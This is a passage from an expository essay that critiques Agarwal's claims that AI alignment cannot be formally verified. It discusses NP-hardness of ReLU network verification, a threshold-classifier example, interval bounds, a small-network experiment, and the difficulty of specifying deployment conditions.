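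One reason is computational difficulty. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a given property is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no method can be fast for every network. For systems that can run any possible program, no method can always give the right answer. These results are well established, but they concern the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved the hardness result for ReLU networks in the same paper that verified most of their ACAS Xu properties. A developer needs a proof for only one network and can choose one that is easy to verify. Agarwal accepts that the result about arbitrary programs doesn't strictly apply to deployed language models, because they read a limited amount of text and calculate with limited precision.

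The other reason is that a fast verifier can examine only finitely many inputs, and an aligned and a misaligned system might behave identically on all of them. Agarwal illustrates this with a classifier that receives a number between 0 and 1, outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different answers only on inputs between those values, so a tester who tries no such input can't tell them apart.

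But Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, not just its answers. Such a verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05, which takes one step and always gives the right result. The proof therefore applies only to verifiers limited to testing. Interval bounds don't have this limitation. In the first section, a few additions covered infinitely many inputs to the two-unit network. If computers could solve NP-hard problems quickly, they could also verify many properties of ReLU networks quickly, so the second reason is not an independent barrier to proof.

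Agarwal's experiment doesn't confirm the theorem either. It uses a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to keep its output at 0.5 or more throughout a square. Interval bounds proved this for up to 49% of the square but not for larger portions. However, 32 ReLU units can divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each one. A complete verifier could check them all quickly and would either finish the proof or find a counterexample.

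The theorems also leave open where specifications come from. Agarwal assumes that somebody has already defined alignment mathematically, as a property of how outputs depend on inputs. Such a definition omits the worn brakes, the fog and the people who read the digits. Agarwal agrees that certification is possible over a limited region that represents the expected conditions of use, but adds that ensuring the region covers the inputs met in deployment is harder than verification.
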